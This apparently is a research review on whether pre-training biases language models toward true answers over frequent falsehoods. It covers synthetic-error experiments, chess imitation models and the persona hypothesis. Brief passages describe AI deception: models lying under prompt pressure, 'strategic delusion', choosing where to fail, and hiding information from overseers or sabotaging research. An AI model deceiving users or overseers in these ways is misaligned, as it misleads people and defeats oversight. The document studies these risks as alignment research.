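# Whether pre-training biases language models toward truthful answers, and in which subjects

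## What a bias toward truth means in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, when an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token across a very large body of text (web pages, books, code, forum posts). Much of that text is wrong. It includes superstition, outdated medicine, propaganda and arithmetic errors. It is not obvious whether a model trained on this mixture still leans toward the true parts, and the answer may well differ between arithmetic and politics.

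The quantity that pre-training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that the network with parameters θ assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

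No term in the formula depends on whether a statement is true. Suppose that in 80 of 100 otherwise identical passages the author writes that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and in the other 20 that it brings nothing. If the model gives the superstition a probability p, its average loss on this choice is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. A model that put p at 0.01, because mirrors do not affect luck, would have a loss of 3.69 instead of the minimum of 0.50. The loss measures how well the model predicts what authors write, so the optimum on this choice is frequency matching, in which each answer gets the probability with which it appears in the text. The mirror example comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which lists the imitation of human web text among the techniques that may lead to untruthful systems. *Truth as a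 Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes the objective as carrying "no prior toward truth".

But that argument is about the best possible score, which real networks do not reach. Most passages in a corpus occur once, and no network has room to store them all, so it must rely on regularities that hold across many passages. Some of those regularities might favour true statements. Developers also choose the text. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leading laboratories put great effort into filtering and annotating their corpora, but they still mainly aim to bring the loss down quickly and have little precise understanding of what each part of the corpus teaches.

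Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. After a medical question, it may produce an answer, a second question, or the rest of a forum thread, so its "answer" has to mean the probability it gives to one continuation compared with the others. Post-training is all training after that point, such as fine-tuning on chosen answers or reinforcement learning against a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of human raters. Post-training can also add errors. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that a reward model trained on flawed human judgement can come to give high scores to subtly incorrect outputs. Commercial chat assistants have gone through post-training, so their good answers alone do not show what pre-training contributed.

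### Truthfulness, honesty, knowledge and calibration

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. One can check truthfulness by comparing a model's statements with the facts. Checking honesty is harder because it requires a definition of belief for a network. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. One can then check honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and measure its knowledge, which the paper calls accuracy, by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

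A model can show knowledge, truthfulness or honesty without the other two. Australia's capital is Canberra, so a model that represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong. If a model answers "Canberra" under neutral questioning but tells a user "Sydney" because the prompt gives it a motive to mislead, it has the knowledge but is neither truthful nor honest. A model could also represent Sydney as the capital but answer "Canberra" because it has learned that raters approve of that word. Its answer would be dishonest, and truthful only by luck. Ren and colleagues add that a lie requires an intent to make the receiver accept the falsehood. This condition matters particularly for base models, which continue novels as readily as encyclopaedias, because a model that writes a mistaken character's lines is not lying.

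*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent has access to from the accuracy of its model of the world. Problems with either can cause honest mistakes. A language model might make such a mistake because its training text never contained a fact, or because the network drew the wrong conclusion from a fact the text did contain. More text might fix the first problem but not the second.

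Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 60% of the answers given 60% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be judged over a set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. If half the statements in a list are true, a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving each one a 50% chance of being true, even if it cannot tell which are true. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly but always reports 60% confidence is accurate but poorly calibrated.

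Calibration also does not guarantee candour. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that is 60% confident of a date for the invention of the steam engine but states it to the user without qualification. Over a hundred such questions, the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the user never sees the underlying probabilities. Whether the unqualified answer is dishonest depends on how one reads the question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats a question under uncertainty as a request for the agent's best guess, which makes the answer honest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an honest agent asserts only what it has warrant to assert, qualifies what is uncertain and withholds what it does not know. The steam-engine answer does not meet this standard, even if the date is correct.

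Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for rules about deployed systems, partly because people can apply it without determining what a model believes. They also argue that a model could meet an honesty standard while stating falsehoods, because training that rewards a falsehood and penalises any gap between the model's statements and beliefs can make the model believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion".

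### Inductive bias, and two questions that are easy to confuse

Training data never fully determine a learner's behaviour. The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both a rule of doubling, which gives 16 next, and a rule in which the steps grow by two each time, which gives 14. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one rule when the data fit several. *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* says that neural networks trained on the same data may generalise differently because their biases differ. UK AISI attributes these biases to the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data, how the text is split into tokens and several other design choices, and says that they govern how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training set.

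"Does pre-training bias a model toward truth?" can mean two things.

One question is whether the base model gives a true answer more probability than its frequency in the text would warrant when the text also contains false answers. Researchers can measure this with the correct share, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the summed probability of all the answers considered. If the correct share is higher than the correct answer's share of those answers in the text, the model has a preference beyond frequency. That preference would have to come from the inductive bias of the network and its optimiser acting on the structure of the text.

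The other question is which rule a model learns when it is fine-tuned after pre-training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on statements that a nurse has marked true or false, and the nurse is right about every one. The labels fit both "say what is true" and "say what the nurse believes", because the two rules give different answers only on statements the nurse would get wrong, and the training set has none of those. Which rule the model learns depends partly on pre-training, because fine-tuning can most readily use distinctions that the network already represents. If a few of the nurse's labels are mistaken, "say what the nurse believes" fits the data better, and the model would have to learn "say what is true" despite the labels. UK AISI raises a related worry about research on model internals, that a method meant to find what the model itself believes might instead find what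 the model thinks a user believes.

An answer to one question does not settle the other. A base model could match the frequencies of claims in its training text exactly, superstitions included, and still have an internal distinction between true and false statements that is clear enough to find with a few labelled examples. A base model could also favour true answers in arithmetic but, after fine-tuning on a careless marker's labels, reproduce the marker's mistakes.

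### A case from grammar

There is good evidence from research on grammar that pre-training can determine which rule a model learns when later data fit more than one. To turn an English statement into a yes/no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb to the front. For "Some xylophones have remembered my yak", moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) and moving the first auxiliary (the linear rule) give the same question. For "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten", the hierarchical rule produces "Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten?" and the linear rule produces "Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten?"

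Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, fine-tuned T5, BART and the multilingual versions of each on this task and on turning active sentences into passive ones. These four networks had been pre-trained to restore damaged passages, which is similar to next-token prediction. Each training set had 100,000 examples. About half were plain copies, and every transformed sentence among the rest was compatible with both rules. They also trained small networks from scratch on the same data. All the networks learned the task, getting at least 93% of outputs entirely correct on new sentences of a familiar form.

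The key test used 10,000 sentences per task on which only the hierarchical rule gives the right result. On English questions, the networks trained from scratch fronted the correct auxiliary 7% to 11% of the time and almost always followed the linear rule otherwise. T5 fronted the correct one 87% of the time, BART 96% and multilingual T5 99%. Multilingual BART averaged only 59%, although it passed 90% at some points during fine-tuning.

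The pre-trained networks were also much larger, so size might have explained the gap. To test this, Mueller and colleagues scrambled the weights of the pre-trained networks and fine-tuned them again, for up to 500 passes through the data. The best accuracy on any task was 50%, which suggests that the preference came from pre-training.

They then looked for direct examples of the rule in the pre-training text. In a sample of 118 million English sentences they found 13 relevant pairs of neighbouring statements and questions, and all 13 also fitted the linear rule. They estimate that multilingual T5's entire English training text contained perhaps two pairs that fit only the hierarchical rule. They concede that the model had probably seen the test set's sentence structures in other contexts, but it can hardly have memorised the transformation. Later work has tried to identify the cause. *Learning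 Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared training objectives and found that only language modelling led consistently to the hierarchical rule on all five of its tasks, which suggests that predicting text contributes something beyond the quantity of data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) emphasises the role of the training data and describes the resulting generalisation as unstable.

This result shows that pre-training can give a model an inductive bias that later training follows, even when nobody has put explicit demonstrations of the favoured rule into the text. It leaves open whether the bias would favour the truth or a labeller's opinion when the two differ. Almost nobody writes questions by the linear rule, so nearly all the evidence in the corpus favours the hierarchical one. But false statements are common throughout the corpus, and knowing what a given sort of person believes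 helps a model predict text. Pre-training might well prepare a model both to answer truthfully and to answer as the labeller would.

### What would count as adequate

A developer who hopes pre-training is enough to make a model truthful in some subject could mean at least three different things by that, and a model can meet one of these standards but not another.

The simplest meaning of a bias toward truth is a low average error rate on the questions people usually ask. But a low average can hide a high error rate on hard questions. If a model gets 1% of 950 easy questions wrong and 60% of 50 hard ones, its overall error rate is only about 4%, even though it is wrong on most of the questions people need help with.

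One could instead require a low error rate on the hardest questions. UK AISI argues for a similar standard in high-stakes settings, where a single error could do large-scale harm and a bound on average performance gives little assurance. Its alignment team is interested in proofs that a training process yields the desired behaviour in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, for some small ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but UK AISI notes that, in the worst case, an advanced model could choose where it fails.

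A bias toward truth can also mean resistance to faulty supervision. A base model may answer accurately but lose that accuracy when a developer fine-tunes it on labels with systematic mistakes. In subjects where the available labels are poor, developers need a model that keeps giving the true answer where the labels are wrong. Testing the base model before fine-tuning does not measure this.

### Where people cannot check the answer

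In subjects with an answer key, whether pre-training biases a model toward truth is mostly of scientific interest, because developers can correct the errors they find. The question matters in practice mainly in subjects without an answer key. Evans and colleagues compare people evaluating systems far more capable than themselves to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

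The alignment team at UK AISI chose honesty as the initial focus of its research agenda. The team thinks honesty, at least in some domains, is probably necessary for superintelligent systems to be safe, because a deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action might cause harm. The team also expects honest systems to be useful early on, since they could help with the rest of alignment research without the risk of sabotage. Finally, the team considers honesty tractable because it is fairly easy to define precisely and can sometimes be verified. The team does not treat honesty as sufficient. An AI system doing research could be honest and still mistaken, so it also matters whether the model's beliefs are true.

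Alignment research is a subject of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples include deciding how much an experiment reveals about a model's behaviour in deployment, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. On such tasks human approval does not indicate correctness, and training on approval leaves a model mostly with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

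They see two ways around this. One is to improve the supervision, for instance by splitting a judgement into parts that people can check. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise to the hard ones. A bias toward truth from pre-training would make the second approach more likely to work, since the easy labels would only have to single out a distinction that the model already makes. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people cannot directly measure generalisation on a task whose results they cannot evaluate. Anyone who relies on it has to predict it, using evidence from subjects where the answers are available.

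## How a model chooses when its training text contradicts itself

A language model can answer correctly more often than the people who wrote its training text and still have no preference for the truth. This happens when the right answers are all the same but the wrong answers vary. If a thousand people work out 17 × 24, everyone who gets it right writes 408. The others write 398, 418, 308 or 48, depending on the mistake they made, so no single wrong answer is very common.

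### Counting documents

Suppose 100 documents answer the same question, 40 of them truthfully and 60 falsely. If the errors are random and split evenly over six wrong answers, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text gives the true answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.1. The true answer is then four times as likely as any other answer, even though most of the documents are wrong. If the errors are coherent, so that all 60 documents repeat the same wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4.

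What a user sees also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the output favours the likeliest tokens. For answers one token long, a temperature T changes each probability p_i to

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. As it falls toward 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. In the 100-document example, the chance of getting the true answer changes like this:

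| Temperature | 60 errors spread over six answers | 60 errors on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the leading answer more likely. The true answer can lead without a majority of the documents, as long as more documents support it than support any single wrong answer. If 40 of 100 documents supported the true answer, for example, it would lead as long as no wrong answer had the support of 40 or more. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the true answer needs a majority to lead.

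At temperature 1, 40% of the answers are correct in both columns, exactly the share of documents that state the truth. So this model has no bias toward the true answer beyond its frequency in the documents, even where greedy decoding gives the true answer every time.

The same limit applies to any method that works by counting. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on datasets extracted from scientific papers, notes that independent errors are outnumbered by the cluster of correct values, but that no purely statistical detector can recognise a repeated error once it has become the majority. Detecting it then requires physical constraints on the value or information about its source. A language model may be able to use both, since its training text contains related facts that a false value would contradict and clues about who wrote each passage.

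Frequency matters in at least one real model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often the facts in a test set appear in the training text of OLMo, an open language model. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated with the probability of correct recall at r = 0.93. This measure covers how often each fact appears, but not how often claims that contradict it appear.

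### Chess models that beat the players they imitate

Chess gives a cleaner test of the voting effect, because players have ratings and an engine can score every move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish to get a rating.

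At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. At temperature 1, neither beat its players, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable under idealised assumptions. A model that matches frequencies perfectly plays a blend of its players' moves, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. Near temperature 0, the model plays the most popular move, which can produce better play than any individual player's.

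For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the expected gain was large. This is consistent with weak players playing sensibly until they blunder, and blundering in different places.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, which supports this explanation. However, they could only measure this in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested. If it is right, stronger amateurs make the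 same mistakes as each other, and a majority vote does not remove mistakes that most of them make.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with written facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that nothing from pre-training could help, and simulated experts who each knew only part of it. When an expert didn't know a fact, the expert's text replaced the correct entity with another of the same type. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' text. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

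The true answer can also become the most common one because people write mostly about what they know. When Abreu and colleagues made experts more likely to write about their own specialities, accuracy approached 100% even when each expert knew only 10% of the facts, or 1%, provided there were enough experts. The result still depends on frequency, because lawyers write more about law than other people do, so the correct legal answer can be frequent in the text even if most people would get it wrong.

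### Measuring a preference beyond frequency

Frequency matching and a low temperature can explain all of these results. To detect any other effect, a researcher needs to know how often each answer appears in the corpus and to list every false answer the corpus could have contained. Konstantin Krestnikov built corpora that meet both conditions for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* and trained small GPT-2-style networks on them from scratch.

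His main corpus has 5,000 math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect derivation. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct derivation multiplies out to 6x + 15, subtracts 4x and gets 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, the generator replaces one step with a plausible miscalculation, which might give 2x + 11. In the version with coherent errors, every problem of a given type follows the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer to this problem is 2x + 5.

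He scored the models with the correct share:

$$\text{correct share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i)}$$

Here c is the correct completion and f_1 to f_n are all the false completions the error generator can produce for that problem. Half of the derivations in the corpus are correct, so a model that matches these frequencies scores exactly 50%, which is the null value.

The more usual test is pair accuracy, the proportion of problems on which a model gives the correct completion more probability than one particular false one. This test can overstate a model's preference for the truth when the error can take several forms. Suppose half the answers in the training text are correct and the rest are split evenly among five false answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each false one 10%. Its pair accuracy is 100%, although it has no preference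 for the correct answer beyond frequency. Comparing probabilities instead of counting wins does not help much, because the correct answer still has 50/(50 + 10), or 83%, of the pair's combined probability.

Results for the largest of the main networks, which had 86 million parameters, show the size of this distortion. Against random errors, its pair accuracy was 87.4%, and the correct completion held 77.6% of the probability when compared with the single false completion in the corpus. The correct share was 59.0%. The network therefore favored correct completions by nine percentage points more than their frequency would predict, but the pairwise measures made this preference look three to four times larger.

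A nine-point lean toward the truth also raises the training loss only slightly. When correct and incorrect answers are equally frequent, the average loss is 0.693 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, which is the best possible prediction, and 0.710 if it gives 0.59. The training objective therefore only weakly discourages a lean of this size.

Smaller networks showed no preference on this corpus. The correct share was 44.1% at 26 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 18.6% at 3.5 million, although pair accuracy at these sizes was between 72% and 89%. The low shares do not mean that small networks favour falsehoods, because a network that cannot do the algebra spreads its probability over many strings, and nearly all the strings on the list are false. Krestnikov checked this by training networks on a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%.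 The 86-million-parameter network scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64.1%. This measure could therefore easily miss a slight preference in a small network.

On a second corpus, where each problem appears once with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.4% of cases. The preference was also present at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and absent only at 3.5 million (50.2%). The results for the largest of these models are therefore consistent across the two corpora, but the size at which the preference first appears differs.

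The preference for correct derivations also persisted when they were in the minority. With two random errors for every correct derivation, a model that matched the training frequencies would be correct 33.3% of the time, while the 86-million-parameter networks were correct 44.9% of the time. With four errors for every correct derivation, frequency matching would give 20%, and the networks reached 36.1%.

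### False rules that hold together

The advantage disappeared against a coherent false rule. Across the four network sizes, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% comes from length. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so shorter strings tend to score higher, and the coherent false completions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. On problems where both completions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, and on the second corpus it was 49.3% to 49.9%. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models slightly favour coherent errors over the truth, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim after correcting for length.

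When the false rule was also more frequent, the models favoured it. The smallest networks favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a coherent rule produces only one false answer per problem. These trained networks are an example of the case in the second column of the 100-document table.

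The difference also appears in the answers the models write. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained on a coherent false rule solved 35.5%. This gap is larger than the difference in correct share because greedy decoding adds the voting effect. Neither group solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

Other work on transformers also finds that patterned errors do more harm than scattered ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models learned addition and then trained on their own answers to increasingly long sums. When the experimenters replaced training answers with random ones, the models tolerated up to 80% corruption. But models trained on self-generated answers did worse than those trained on randomly corrupted answers of about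 the same accuracy, because a model's own mistakes are biased in a consistent direction. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a finding by Havrilla and Iyer that language models can learn from data with many isolated miscalculations, but even a few errors that carry through all the later steps do real damage.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by swapping entities such as people, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a fixed mapping that might turn every mention of one city into the same other city. With the fixed mapping, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7% at the four sizes, so the models did not filter out coherent falsehoods in prose either. With random swaps it was about 70%, but this is little evidence that the models favored truth. A typical paragraph had eight swapped entities, which allowed so many possible false versions that a model that only matched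 frequencies would pick the true version in nearly every comparison.

He then tried paragraphs with a single entity, where he could list the roughly 2,800 possible false names. Even a network trained on unaltered Wikipedia assigned only 5.6% of the probability to the correct name. The correct share is a useful measure for small mathematical problems, but these networks have learned too little about the world for it to be useful for facts.

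Unlike these rules, a false rule in the real world usually has consequences that conflict with other things people write. If a(b + c) equalled ab + c, for example, invoices would not add up. In one experiment, Krestnikov tied coherent-error problems to checks in other areas of mathematics, and pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest networks and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. He did not measure the correct share for this condition, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a coherent error may survive mainly where it is isolated, like a rumour about an obscure person.

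### Does truth compress better?

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to a hypothesis about why a model might favor correct answers. A few rules generate every correct answer in algebra, so those answers have a short description, whereas a network can reproduce random mistakes only by storing each one. If training pushes a network toward short descriptions of its data, it should learn the rules more precisely than the mistakes.

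*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* offers independent support for the idea that language models compress their training text. It argues that models keep only the information relevant to their objective, and that pre-training brings them close to a theoretical bound on such compression. Such models could still keep common falsehoods, since these help to predict text.

Krestnikov states the hypothesis with the minimum description length principle, which measures a theory by the number of bits needed to write down both the theory and the data given the theory. For a corpus that mixes a correct system T₁ with a false system T₂, the total is

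$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

The first two terms are the lengths of the descriptions of the two systems. Each z_i records which system produced answer a_i, and the last term is the length needed to encode the answers once the system is known. Random errors make the false system longer to describe, so the model should favor true answers, and at 86 million parameters it did. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so the model should favor neither, and it nearly always showed no preference.

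The hypothesis also implies that the truth's advantage should grow as the false system gets longer. Krestnikov tested this in two experiments and now treats both as evidence against it.

In one experiment, each incorrect solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. A complete description of the text has to record every choice, so adding rules should have favored correct solutions. In the smallest networks, pair accuracy did rise, from 79.1% with two false rules to 90.1% with ten, but the correct share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.

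In the other experiment, a single false rule relied on a stored list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct completion's share against the one false completion in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the list grew. The full correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four list sizes. In both experiments the model became less able to predict which false answer would appear, and that uncertainty shows up in pairwise measures as a preference for the truth.

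Networks of every size favoured the truth over the rule with a single constant, with a correct share between 55.6% and 63.0%, even though the rule was perfectly coherent and gave only one false answer per problem. So a network can sometimes penalise a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov built this rule differently from his other coherent rules and does not know which property made the difference.

What did move the correct share was whether the model could predict which false answer would come next. Krestnikov tested this with false answers to multiplication problems, using larger networks based on the design of Qwen3, an open model family. In the key condition, the false answer was the true product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset applied. A network can learn this. In other conditions the choice depended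 on more digits, or on all the numbers in the problem, which made it harder or impossible to learn. He scored these conditions against the same large set of possible false answers as the random errors. The correct shares, in per cent, were:

| How the false answer was chosen | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| from all the numbers in the problem | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
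| from two digits | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| from one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| by one coherent rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

A model that chose each answer as often as it appeared in training would be right between 50% and 51.3% of the time on these problems. The network chooses the true answer slightly more often than this when the errors are unpredictable, and less often when it can predict them from one digit. The small advantage shows no sign of growing over a sevenfold increase in network size.

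At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability against the false answer that the digit selects, so the one-digit row does not show a preference for falsehood. The missing probability went to other false answers that the rule did not select. A network might have moved toward the false system as a whole, or it might just have been less sure of its multiplication. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because he deleted the networks' weights after scoring them.

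The results are therefore consistent with only a weak form of the compression hypothesis. Large enough networks give unpredictable errors somewhat less probability than their frequency warrants, but usually don't do so for errors that follow a learnable rule. A learnable rule also takes less space to store, so this difference is compatible with compression, but it does not measure compression. The stronger claim, that a network lowers a falsehood's probability in proportion to the length of its description, failed both tests.

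Research on much simpler networks helps explain how rules and errors can coexist. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained on half of all possible sums and replaced up to 80% of the answers with random wrong ones. Each sum appeared with only one answer, so a network could not identify errors by comparing answers to the same sum and would have to find the rule by combining evidence across different sums.

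Large networks learned the rule, but they also memorised the wrong answers, and at 80% corruption this spoiled their answers to new sums. Liu and Lu then reduced each neuron to its strongest periodic component, the part that performs clock arithmetic. The reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly, which shows that the original had learned the rule despite the errors.

Networks too small to memorise all the errors often gave the true answer even to sums that were mislabelled in the training data, as the compression hypothesis would predict. But the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier in training than the correct ones, which counts against the common view that networks learn regularities before exceptions. The training was also very unlike pre-training, since the networks went over the same few thousand sums 200,000 times.

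### How much weight the results can bear

The main evidence for a preference that frequency does not explain comes from a single-author preprint by Krestnikov, which no independent group appears to have replicated. He withdrew three claims from the first version after his own controls contradicted them, and he has released the code, the corpus generators and the results of individual runs. This openness makes the remaining claims more credible, but the withdrawn claims show how easily a reasonable-looking measure can suggest a preference that does not exist.

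The nine-point preference on the main corpus was measured on problems the networks had trained on. In a separate set of runs scored on new problems, the correct share against random errors was 45.5% at 86 million parameters. It reliably exceeded the null only in the Qwen3-style networks of 418 million parameters and above. A GPT-2-style network of 413 million parameters reached 51.2%, which was inconclusive, so the effect may depend partly on the architecture. The networks above a billion parameters were trained for less than half of one pass through their training text, with two random seeds for most conditions. Current commercial models are much larger than these networks.

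Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, where one side is right, the errors are easy to list and a short rule generates every true answer. Many facts have no such rule. A network can't derive the year a minor composer died from arithmetic or geography, so the true date and a false one are equally arbitrary. A compression account therefore gives little reason to expect the network to favour either date, except according to how often each appears in the training text.

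Several other groups study conflicting text with invented biographies. *Formality is Favored* (2024) gives models two incompatible accounts of the same fictional person, written in different styles. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) further pre-trains existing models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have conflicting biographies. Since the people do not exist, neither version is true, so these experiments cannot detect a preference for truth. They can show which features of a text make a model adopt its claims, or where in the network a conflict is represented.

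It is also unclear which forms of a question to group together when counting the documents that support each answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) removed the true statements of certain facts from a training set, added 800 false examples for each fact, and trained two small models on the result. Both models gave the false answer to all 55 test prompts, including 11 that contained the truth. But when asked for the same facts in reverse, the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the true answer in 10 of 11 cases, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of frequency. Still, the training set overwhelmingly favored the false answer in one form of the question, and the larger model mostly kept giving the true answer in other forms.

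## Whether models learn which kinds of sources to believe

The words before a claim often indicate what kind of author is writing. A model that uses them can predict text better than one that only counts documents, which would give a medical journal and a conspiracy forum equal weight. For example, a page that begins "Bombshell!" is more likely to go on to say that a vaccine causes cancer than a page in the dry style of a health agency. If authors who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about other subjects, and write in similar ways, inferring the kind of author also provides some evidence about whether the next claim is true.

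Earlier work had found that researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) proposed the persona hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* to explain how this could happen without truth labels in training. They assume that no single source is right about everything, so a general notion of truth has to link authors who are reliable in different fields. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context which group of authors the text comes from, represents that group internally, and writes as that group would. They also hypothesize that it can do this for truthful authors only if their writing has features in common.

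A simplified calculation shows what the model would gain:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{context}) = r\,t_R + (1-r)\,t_U$$

Here r is the probability, given the context, that the author is reliable, and t_R and t_U are how often reliable and unreliable authors state the truth. Suppose the two groups write equally often about a question, with t_R = 90% and t_U = 30%. If 80% of the reliable pages and 20% of the unreliable ones are formal, then after a formal opening r is 0.8 and the true answer has a probability of 78%. After an informal opening, r is 0.2 and the probability is 42%. If both groups are formal equally often, the opening is no evidence of reliability, so r stays at 0.5 and the probability at 60%.

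Averaged over both openings, the model still gives the true answer a probability of 60%, the same as its frequency in the text. A persona alone therefore does not make the model favor the true answer beyond its frequency. It lets the model match frequencies separately for each kind of author, and a prompt or some fine-tuning can then select the reliable kind.

### What a question reveals about its answer

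Joshi and colleagues looked for personas in Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. For each question, they recorded Alpaca's activations before it began to answer, and a judge model then labeled its answer as truthful or not. They trained a probe on half the questions to predict that label from the recorded activations alone.

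On the other half, the best probe reached an F1 score of about 65% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms), averaged over 20 runs. A probe on the instruction that preceded every question did no better than guessing, and the score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question. Including the finished answer raised it only slightly. This fits the hypothesis, because a question such as "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" already suggests an unreliable author. The probe could instead be detecting questions that are hard for Alpaca. Joshi and colleagues tested the six largest topics separately, and the probe beat guessing in five of them, so it is not just detecting hard topics. It could still be detecting hard questions, because questions within one topic also differ in difficulty.

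Their fine-tuning experiment is more telling. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts were unrelated, so learning that blood type has no effect on personality could not help with a question about weather and climate. They also fine-tuned copies on false answers, and on equal amounts of two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to see whether practice at answering questions was enough. The percentages of truthful answers were:

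| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, judge model | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| true answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
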